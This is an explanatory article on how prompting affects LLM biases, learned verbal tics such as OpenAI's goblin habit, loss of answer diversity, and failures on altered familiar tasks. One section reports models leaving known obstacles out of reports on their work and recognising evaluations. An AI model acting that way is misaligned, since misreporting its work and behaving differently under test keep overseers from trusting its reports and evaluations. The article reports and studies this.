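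Telling a model to follow the wrong procedure can make its answers worse. In an earlier round, Jhang told models to start from a prior, shift it for the evidence and then give a final estimate. That procedure suits questions about updating a belief, but these questions needed a weighted average. On unusual answer scales, such as 0 to 13, the gap for GPT-4o-mini rose from 13 to 33 points. But the same instruction cut the gap for Nemotron 3.5 from 22 to 11. An instruction to "reason step by step" is safer if it names the right steps.

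The procedure also includes the order in which a model reads the evidence. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents that search for evidence with models given all of it at the start. Putting the document supporting the wrong answer first on the results page swayed nine of ten searching models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models were given every document in full, the order had a detectable effect on only one of the ten. The two set-ups also differed in how much evidence the models saw, so order isn't the only possible cause. Still, a user who already has the relevant documents can paste them all in, which is easier than warning an agent not to trust its first result.

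### Adding detail

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested whether a more detailed prompt protects a model from bias. They wrote 220 scenarios covering eight biases, filled in the details 25 ways and gave each version to 45 models at five levels of prompt detail. Level 1 is only a minimal question. Level 2 adds basic context and a clear statement of the task, level 3 lists subtasks, level 4 describes a good answer, and level 5 supplies true background information. The table shows the share of biased answers for four of the eight biases.

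| Level of detail | Anchoring | Framing | Availability | Overattribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 52.7% | 27.8% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 49.1% | 17.9% | 41.5% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 43.9% | 13.2% | 47.7% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 46.2% | 12.9% | 45.3% |
| 5 | 35.7% | 45.1% | 13.4% | 46.1% |

Availability bias is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, as when a friend's story about an emergency landing makes flying seem more dangerous than driving. This bias fell by 14.9 points, the largest improvement in the study. Framing fell by up to 8.8 points and anchoring by only 3.8.

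Overattribution increased instead. This is the error of blaming someone's character for behaviour that may have an outside cause, such as deciding that an irritable job candidate is a poor fit without asking whether something is wrong. The paper reports an increase of up to 8.8 points, but its averages rise by 14.4 points between levels 1 and 3. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the extra detail drew attention to the misleading parts of the story.

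The prompts at levels 3 and 4 often told the model to consider each option carefully and to be "objective", "accurate" and "fair". They mixed detail with an appeal to be rational, so detail alone may not explain the improvement. Adding true background information at level 5 did not further improve the average over all eight biases. The scores also call for some caution, because software inferred each answer from matching phrases and the tone of nearby words, and counted irrelevant replies as resistance to bias.

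### Plans already in place

Status quo bias wasn't among those eight biases, and earlier studies disagree about whether models favour the current option or a change. The largest recent result comes from the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), in which researchers gave 11 models more than 7,500 questions about vehicles, recipes, home heating and climate policy, in nearly 55,000 prompts. When asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models answered yes 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% if it was new.

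Some of that gap may be reasonable. An existing plan has usually survived an earlier decision, and abandoning it can be costly. Jhang removed these reasons by telling models that chance had decided which option was current and that switching was free. Across 32 everyday decisions, labelling an option as current generally had only small effects, and no status quo test gave a confirmed result. But advice from an independent adviser changed the answers a lot. This suggests an existing plan sways a model partly because its existence implies that someone had good reasons for choosing it. The comparison is loose, though, because Jhang asked how likely an option was to be better for someone, not whether to go ahead with it.

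The Waterloo results on cars are harder to excuse in this way. The models took local conditions into account, recommending electric vehicles more often to users who said they were in Norway than to users in Canada. But in both countries, they recommended electric vehicles less often than people were already buying them.

Seth Wynes, a professor at Waterloo, advises users to ask the model to make the case for doing something new. The university's announcement gives no figures on how well this works. The request should bring up arguments that the default answer leaves out, but the reply can't count as a recommendation because the user asked for only one side. To check a recommendation, a user can ask again in a new conversation with the current option and the alternative swapped, stating both times what switching would require. If the model backs whichever option is presented as current, it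 is probably responding to that label.

### Where warnings have worked

Awareness prompts have worked better against the *bandwagon effect*, a pull towards whatever the majority believes. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) found that a reminder about bias helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mainly on this effect. They didn't test anchoring, framing or status quo bias. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result. It examines how biased messages from a user affect eight models, and classes the bandwagon effect and availability bias as "suppressible" and anchoring as "inert". It suggests that an explicit bias in the conversation triggers a resistance that the models learned in post-training.

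The most likely reason for the difference is that ignoring a cue helps only when the model has something else to base its answer on. If a prompt includes the claim that 90% of people choose option B, a model that ignores the claim can still answer from its own knowledge. The same is true of a threat. *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) uses a test prompt with a threat of "severe punishment" for wrongly choosing option A, and its proposed remedy has the model identify such a bias, analyse it and then correct for it. An anchor is just as easy to spot, but a model that ignores it may have no other basis for its estimate.

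The results for gpt-oss-120B fit this explanation. On general-knowledge questions its median anchoring index was exactly zero, with or without a label, so a warning had nothing to correct. On invented quantities it more or less repeated the anchor, and a warning gave it no better information to use. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* acknowledges that using the only number available may be rational rather than a bias. A warning has the best chance of helping with quantities that a model knows roughly, but the study didn't include any. Even with those, "don't be influenced by this number" doesn't tell the model how far to move its estimate.

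The wording of the warning probably matters too. In the same study, gpt-oss-120B conformed to a group's opinion mainly when the prompt named the conformity effect, which is close to the opposite of what Sumita and colleagues found. They reminded the model to guard against bias, whereas only naming the effect may suggest that the user wants the famous experiment's usual result.

Some of the more hopeful evidence comes from questioning a model after it has answered. *Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes asking its title question as a follow-up, and gives examples in which a model then identifies biases in its own reply. Unlike a warning given beforehand, the follow-up gives the model a specific answer to inspect. But examples don't show how often the method works, and a model might find fault with a sound answer just as readily. A proper test would use the same follow-up on unbiased answers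 and count how many get worse.

A user can often avoid anchoring by rewriting the question. Knipper and colleagues recommend replacing "Do I need more than X of Y?" with "How much Y should I get?", which removes the anchor. When the number has to come up, as with a supplier's quote, the user can first ask for an independent estimate in a new conversation and mention the quote afterwards.

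## Suppressing habits learned in post-training

Rewriting a question can remove an anchor, because the anchor is part of the prompt. A habit of style comes from the model's weights and can appear in answers to almost any question, so an instruction can discourage it but not remove it. OpenAI's trouble with goblins is an unusually well-documented example.

### How a reward for one personality spread

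In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Most people would hardly notice one "little goblin" in a metaphor, and the company wasn't especially alarmed.

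The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time there was a clue. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

The model's role in the Nerdy system prompt was a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". That wording could lead to some whimsy, but the published part of the prompt has no mention of creatures.

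OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model produces answers and a reward score determines which become more likely. For each task, it compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that didn't. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. A reward unaffected by the words would have done so in about half. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were in any of them.

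Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Suppose mentions doubled from 78 to 156 per 10,000 answers with the prompt, and from 1 to 2 without it. Doubling rates this low adds about 0.7 to the log-odds in both cases. On the Bayesian account, this equal increase looks like a change in the model's prior for goblins, while the evidence from the Nerdy prompt stayed the same.

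Reusing the model's answers as training data probably made the habit stronger. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, so the model produced more answers like them. OpenAI then used answers written by the model as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. These examples could pass on the habit even without the Nerdy prompt. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

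OpenAI says only that the evidence suggests this explanation. Training a second model without the Nerdy reward would have been a more direct test, but an expensive one.

### The ban in Codex

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data that contained them. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the company added a ban to the Codex system prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the ban, which forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or "other animals or creatures" unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously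 relevant" to the request.

Including "other animals or creatures" in the ban was sensible because banning goblins alone might have produced more trolls, just as GPT-4o switched to 37 when Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42. But even the broader wording wouldn't prevent a new habit unrelated to animals or creatures.

It isn't clear how well the ban works, because OpenAI's post gives no rate of creature mentions with and without it. The post includes a command that starts Codex with the goblin line deleted, so anyone with access to GPT-5.5 in Codex could have made the comparison, but it would take many runs. If 1% of answers mention a creature without the ban, 300 answers in each condition would produce about three mentions without it, too few to distinguish a ban that halves the rate from one that does nothing. A fair test would also include tasks where an animal belongs in the answer,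 such as naming the variables in a program for a vet, to see whether the ban suppresses those mentions too.

### Reports that leave out obstacles

A more serious habit appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles, such as a missing file, when they reported on their work. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this habit "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added in Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

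So prompting can apparently reduce this habit a good deal, at least in one product. A developer who uses GPT-6.2 in other software can't assume that the same instructions are in place, and may need to write similar ones. Checking that they work is harder than with goblins, because a reader can't tell from the model's report that it left out an obstacle. The tester has to create one, for instance by deleting a file that the task requires, and then check whether the report mentions it.

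The model may also behave differently if it recognises such a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. An instruction that works on an obviously staged task might therefore work less well on a real one. Putting the obstacle in ordinary work would reduce that risk.

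### How much variety models lose

Post-training can also make a model return to the same few answers, which researchers call *mode collapse*. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this with 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. They ran each request 50 times on each of 25 models and converted every answer into an *embedding*, a vector that represents its meaning. Two answers with the same meaning have a similarity close to 1, while answers to unrelated requests mostly score between 0.1 and 0.2.

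In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Switching to another model may therefore add less variety than a user expects.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one calling time a river and the other calling it a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs from the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But much of the similarity comes from answering the same request in the same chatty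 register.

The repetition is still easy to see without embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, though, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study has a usable set of human answers, so nobody knows how much more often models choose a river than people do.

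### Why the typical answer wins

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the people whose ratings guide post-training. Psychologists have long found that people like familiar, predictable text. If raters do too, the reward for an answer is roughly

reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model),

where α measures how much the raters favour typical text. Training then raises the reward while penalising the model for moving away from the base model, with a strength β. The ideal result of that trade-off gives each answer a probability proportional to

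(base probability)^γ × e^(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Any preference for typical text makes γ greater than 1, which widens the gaps in probability between equally good answers. The invented example below has three equally good jokes and γ = 5.

| Joke | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 92% |
| B | 30% | 7% |
| C | 20% | 1% |

The raters only mildly prefer A, but the model now produces it nearly every time. Training has widened the gap between A and C from 0.9 to 4.6 in log-odds, so an instruction needs about five times as much evidence to make C as likely as A. Raising the temperature narrows the gap, but it also weakens the quality term that keeps bad answers rare.

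Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters have this preference using 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset. The answers in each pair responded to the same question and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measured typicality. Some of this preference could be reasonable, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable.

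The paper's own results suggest that ratings aren't the main cause in every model. On a poem-writing task, the base version of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, had a diversity score (1 minus the average similarity) of 45.4%. After training on example answers, it scored 20.8% when asked for one poem at a time, and after training on preferences it scored 10.8%. About 70% of the loss came before the model learned from any ratings. Imitating a narrow set of examples may reduce diversity more than the raters' taste does, much as fine-tuning on the model's own answers helped to spread the goblins.

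### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling that needs only a prompt. For example, the user asks for five stories about a bear instead of one, each with a probability, and tells the model to sample them at random from the full range of possible answers. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below a threshold, such as 0.10. Lowering the threshold makes the answers more varied.

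The reasoning is that a model with little variety gives its most typical reply, but which reply is typical depends on what the prompt requests. A request for a joke gets the most familiar one, while a request for a set of jokes with probabilities gets a spread that resembles the one learned in pretraining. This is consistent with Jang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split but couldn't produce one by answering repeatedly. When asked to name a US state, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas, but when Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the averaged probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining dataset.

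In creative writing, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those produced by asking for one at a time. After preference training, Tulu kept about 66.8% of its base model's diversity with the method and 23.8% without it. In one example, three ordinary requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" all produced stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes from her partner's bed. The method produced stories about a friend's farewell email, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

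The human ratings are more convincing because rewording can change an embedding without adding an idea. People scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list gave over 90% of the improvement, because a model usually avoids repeating a joke it has just told. Probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, but less in the larger models.

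*Verbalized Sampling* reports that the method also beat plain lists on questions with many correct answers, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear advantage there. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, simply asking for all of them covered 89.8% of the possible answers, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 68.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 88.6% and 79.2%. A different prompt that also asked for probabilities covered 84.3% with GPT-4o and 89.8% with Llama, so the original prompt's wording seems to have lowered coverage more than the request for probabilities did. Simply asking for all the answers is probably the better choice for someone who wants a complete list.

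Asking for originality in a single answer has less effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model to work out which metaphor most language models would choose and then avoid it. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The labelling model also failed to classify about twice as many answers as before, which makes the result harder to interpret.

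A company that wants different users to see different answers should also have its software pick one of the listed answers at random, because always showing the first would bring back much of the repetition.

### Hiding a habit and removing it

The Codex ban doesn't change GPT-5.5's weights. If the line is deleted from the prompt, the model goes back to mentioning goblins, and any other product built on the model needs its own ban. Retiring the Nerdy personality also changed only the prompt. It reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4, but it couldn't remove the habit where it had spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt.

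A ban that works today may also be too weak for the next model. Suppose it divides the odds that an answer mentions a creature by 20. If a model mentions creatures in 2% of its answers, the ban lowers that to 0.1%. If further training raises the underlying rate to 20%, the same ban lowers it only to 1.2%, more than ten times the earlier 0.1%, and users start to notice again. Anyone who tests the model only with the ban in place could miss the increase until then.

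Removing the habit requires changing what the next model learns, so OpenAI dropped the reward and filtered the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, and in April 2026 it was too early to say how well they would work on its successors. A filter catches only the tics that someone has noticed, and a crude one would also remove legitimate mentions of frogs.

Prompts can still influence later models when developers train those models on the responses. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition maths problems, then trained small Qwen models on the problems with worked solutions. The Qwen models averaged 32.8% on three maths tests before this training. Their average fell to 30.6% when the prompt had asked for one problem at a time, and rose to 36.1% when it had asked for several at once, each with a probability. *PRISM* (2026) describes a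 similar danger in reinforcement learning, where a model that keeps producing variants of one solution gets little feedback on other approaches and stops improving.

A developer who trains the next model on answers from a product whose prompt bans goblins may likewise pass on fewer mentions of them, provided the ban works. To find out whether the next model has lost the habit, the developer has to run it without the ban and count how often it mentions goblins.

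## Asking for something that looks familiar but is not

A very familiar pattern causes trouble when a request looks like something common in the training text but one detail makes the usual answer wrong. This happens in a narrower set of cases than the goblin habit, which makes a model mention goblins in answers to unrelated questions. Suppose someone asks how many crossings a farmer needs to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage over a river in a boat that holds all of them at once. The answer is one. In the well-known puzzle, the boat has room for only one of the three besides the farmer, and the answer is seven. A model that answers seven has solved the well-known puzzle instead of the one in the prompt.

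To test whether a model is following the prompt or a familiar pattern, researchers take a task that is common in training data, change one detail so that the familiar answer is wrong, state the change in the prompt, and compare accuracy on the two versions. The altered version should be no harder for someone who follows the instructions. Counting how many wrong answers match the familiar one also helps, because a model that is following the pattern will mostly make that error, while a model that lacks the skill will make varied errors.

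### A cipher with an unusual shift

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13, which internet forums often use to hide spoilers, is over 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12. The decoding method is the same for both. To decode "Iqxx" with a shift of 12, the reader counts back 12 places from each letter, so I becomes W, q becomes e and each x becomes l, which gives "Well".

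GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This answer is fluent English, but only its first four words have the right lengths. The prompt had stated the shift and given a worked example.

The researchers repeated this for all 25 possible shifts with 100 sentences from a news site. GPT-4 decoded 82% of them with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on every other shift. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the three most common in a large collection of web text. A shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. The amount of counting a shift requires doesn't explain the results, because accuracy on a shift of 2 would then fall between the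 scores for 1 and 3, and it was only 2%.

The scores don't match frequency perfectly, since a shift of 13 is by far the most common of the three but had the lowest score. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have a different mix of documents from the collection they used to count frequencies.

They found the same pattern in other pairs of tasks.

| Task | Common version | Rare version | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rare |
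|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming an acronym | First letters | Second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Simple arithmetic | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Writing in Pig Latin | Add "-ay" | Add "-uv" | 39% | 13% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical | Reverse alphabetical | 80% | 32% |
| Sorting numbers | Ascending | Descending | 82% | 80% |

The common calculation in the second row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last row is a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers equally well both ways. So reversing an order isn't hard for GPT-4 in general.

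Accuracy also depends on how probable the answer is. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made by swapping in unlikely words and shuffling the order, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The Bayesian account explains this well. The coded letters are the evidence, and they allow only one answer. But a model that decodes them imperfectly has several candidates, and the prior favors the one that looks most like normal text.

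McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks are harder for these models, not that the models can't do them. They used simple prompts and acknowledge that more elaborate ones can raise accuracy a lot.

A model might also fail an altered task because it misunderstood the change. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) checks for this with a separate question that tests whether the model understood the new condition. One of its tasks asks what Python code would do if the language numbered the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did substantially worse on the altered tasks than on the originals, with or without step-by-step reasoning. It usually beat random guessing, though, so it wasn't just reciting stored answers.

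### The same tests on a reasoning model

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*) gave some of these tasks to o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers. Most of the gap in performance between common and rare tasks had disappeared. The model scored 100% on forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% on forming them from second letters.

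Scores that close to perfect can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview sorted substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the hidden sentences were less probable, o1-preview decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, with almost the same accuracy, so the extra reasoning seems to have made up for the unfamiliarity.

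On the cipher task, o1-preview's accuracy still fell from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable, a drop of about 2.6 in log-odds. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% to 13%, a drop of about 1.9. o1-preview was much more accurate on both kinds of sentence, but by this measure familiarity affected it at least as much. A fair test of a current model would have to be harder still, because perfect scores on both the familiar and unfamiliar versions would not show whether familiarity matters.

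### Games in which the usual winner loses

*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tested 14 newer models with board games. Each model was given a picture of a finished game, such as tic-tac-toe or Reversi, and had to name the winner or the loser. Some prompts gave the normal rule and others reversed it, so that in tic-tac-toe a player with three in a row lost. The boards were identical, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the rule.

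On average, the models were right 67.1% of the time with the normal rule and 52.5% with the reversed one, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 did better, but its accuracy still dropped from 88.0% to 76.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that scored higher with the reversed rule (71.7%, up from 66.8%).

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy overall but left a gap, which Alam almost removed by replacing "winner" and "loser" with the made-up labels KAP and POM. For reversed tic-tac-toe, Alam told the model that a player with three in a row is POM and the other player is KAP, then asked it to identify one of them.

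| Wording | Normal rule | Reversed rule | Normal rule, with reasoning | Reversed rule, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Winner" and "loser" | 67.1% | 52.5% | 85.0% | 74.1% |
| KAP and POM | 65.4% | 63.1% | 84.8% | 84.1% |
| KAP and POM, with KAP defined as the favorable outcome | 66.2% | 53.5% | 85.5% | 77.3% |

The last row has the same rule and labels as the row above, but adds a definition that only connects KAP with winning. The definition doesn't help in reading the board, yet adding it brought back most of the errors when the models answered directly. The models could evidently apply the reversed rule about as well as the normal one, as long as nothing in the prompt suggested the usual meaning of a win.

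When a request reverses a familiar rule, it may therefore help to avoid the word associated with the old rule, or to ask about the underlying fact. When Alam asked directly which player had more or fewer pieces, or who had formed the line, the gap was only about 2 points. These changes will probably work better than repeating the rule with more emphasis, though Alam didn't test emphasis.

### Counting in altered pictures

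New vocabulary helps less when a picture triggers the familiar answer. *Vision-language models* take images as well as text. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, which the language model processes along with the prompt's words. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed such models pictures of familiar things with a small change, such as an Adidas-like logo with four stripes or a chicken with three legs, and asked them to count the stripes or legs.

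The five models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones they averaged 17.05%, and about three quarters of all their answers were the familiar ones. That average overstates how well they counted, because one of the seven categories consisted of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where the models scored about 51%, no better than guessing. The average for the other six categories is 11.4%, and for animals' legs it is 2.1%.

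Telling the models to look carefully made very little difference. Vo and colleagues told them not to rely on prior knowledge and to "answer only based on what is visible in the image", and in a separate test asked them to double-check their answers. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of pictures and gave 16 models a more specific warning that some images were digitally altered, that the counts might be unrealistic, and that they should count only what they actually saw.

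| Pictures and models | Added to the prompt | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, five models | Rely only on the image | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Vo and colleagues, five models | Double-check the answer | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, 16 models | Images may be altered | 49.5% | 53.8% |
| Animals only, GPT-4.1 | Two examples | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Animals only, GPT-4.1 | Two examples and a hint | 9.5% | 60.8% |
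| Animals only, o4-mini | Two examples and a hint | 0.2% | 8.3% |

The instruction to rely on the image and the warning about alterations each multiplied the average odds of a correct answer by only 1.1 to 1.2. The invented instruction in the log-odds example multiplied the odds by about 20.

The hint in the last two rows helped GPT-4.1 much more. It stated that the animal had an unusual number of legs, which rules out the familiar answer. But GPT-4.1 may not have counted any better. Every altered animal had exactly one extra leg, and one of the two examples showed a five-legged animal, so a model could score well by adding one to the usual number. The results for o4-mini show that a model can stop giving the familiar answer without counting correctly. With the hint, the share of its answers that matched the familiar number fell from 97% to 13%, but it was right only 8% of the time.

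Alzahrani and colleagues also tried the kind of renaming that worked in the board games, replacing the subject's name with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot". Accuracy hardly changed, because the model could still recognize the parrot from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted worked slightly better, raising accuracy by 4.3 points, the same as the written warning. In the earlier study, removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points. The best way to weaken a familiar pattern seems to be to remove whatever triggers it, which for a picture means editing the picture.

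### Results for models from 2026

Newer models do better on only some of these pictures. Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which scored 30.7% on their test. It counted the pieces on altered chessboards correctly 85% of the time, but the legs on altered animals only 5% of the time. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports similarly uneven results. On its counting questions, GPT-5 fell from 93.2% on original images to 15.1% on altered ones, and 84.5% of its answers to the altered ones were the familiar number. But in the industrial category, it did better on the altered images (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

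*CounterCount* tests the most recent models with published figures, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Its 554 pairs of pictures mostly involve small numbers, so the counting itself is easy. People who saw each picture for only a few seconds scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. The 16 models averaged 91.6% on normal pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, below two open models with about 30 billion parameters. In 77% of all the models' errors on altered pictures, the answer was the familiar number. The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. When an animal was missing a leg, for example, they gave the usual number around 65% of the time.

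These figures probably understate what the same models can do, because Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off in the main test. When they turned it on for four open models, accuracy rose by only 3.8 points on average, but they didn't try this with the two commercial models. ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* reports industry-leading scores for its 2026 model on the test by Vo and colleagues, though a model could lead the field there and still get many of the pictures wrong.

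Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of one small model's vision encoder, and it told four-legged animals from five-legged ones 95% of the time. The complete model, given the same pictures, answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The encoder's output therefore contained information about the extra leg that the language model didn't use, which suggests that poor vision isn't the cause of the error. A classifier trained specifically to look for a fifth leg has an easier job than a model that has to answer any question, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by that alone.

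### Telling a model which part of an image to use

If the information reaches the language model, a better prompt might get the model to use it. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues tested this in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (November 2026), using pictures that combine several objects. A picture might have photos of two objects side by side, or the name of one object written across a photo of another. The model then chose from 16 possible answers, and its choice showed which part of the picture it had used.

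With a neutral question, the models' preferences varied. Software then searched for the prompt, such as a request to describe only the left half, that best steered each model towards each part. The researchers tested these prompts on objects not used in the search. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, chose the intended object. The last column is for a form of soft prompting that adds the learned vectors to the image inside the vision encoder.

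| Part of the picture to use | Neutral question | Best prompt found | Learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 53.3% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Written word | 12.0% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Photo in the background | 47.1% | 63.2% | 97.3% |
| Fine detail | 44.2% | 58.2% | 87.4% |
| Green channel | 47.1% | 48.8% | 86.2% |
| Red channel | 32.6% | 33.0% | 44.7% |
| Blue channel | 20.3% | 29.0% | 29.7% |

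A prompt raised the rate at which the model chose the written word from 12% to nearly 99%, so prompting can reverse a strong default preference. In the four models tested this way, prompts produced the requested choice of left or right, top or bottom, and word or object 96% to 100% of the time. Larger Qwen models were also easier to steer, on average, across all the kinds of picture.

A digital image stores separate amounts of red, green and blue. When the researchers put a different photo in each of these color channels, however, no prompt moved any model's choice of channel by more than 9 points. Gavrikov and colleagues trained classifiers on each layer of the models to see what information was available. The classifiers could identify the objects in the left and right halves 96–99% of the time, but those in the color channels at most 49% of the time. A prompt can only select from what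 the language model receives, so it's no surprise that asking for the red photo had little effect.

The learned vectors can overcome this limit in some cases. They raised the result for the background photo from 63% to 97%, but did little for the blue channel. They work partly by changing what the vision encoder passes on. The information was already in the picture, but ordinary words couldn't make the encoder extract it.

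Worked examples can be very effective with text, but here they failed almost completely. Each prompt included five examples that followed one part of the picture. When the examples called for the top photo, Gemma-4-E4B chose it only 4.6% of the time, down from 48.9%. When they called for the bottom photo, it chose that 95.4% of the time. Adding examples therefore made it choose the bottom photo whatever they showed. The models often recognised the rule but didn't follow it. For pictures with a written word, they described the rule correctly 74–100% of the time when asked to explain the examples, but followed it only 3–35% of the time. A correct explanation of an instruction is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow it.

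### Whether models can only recombine their training data

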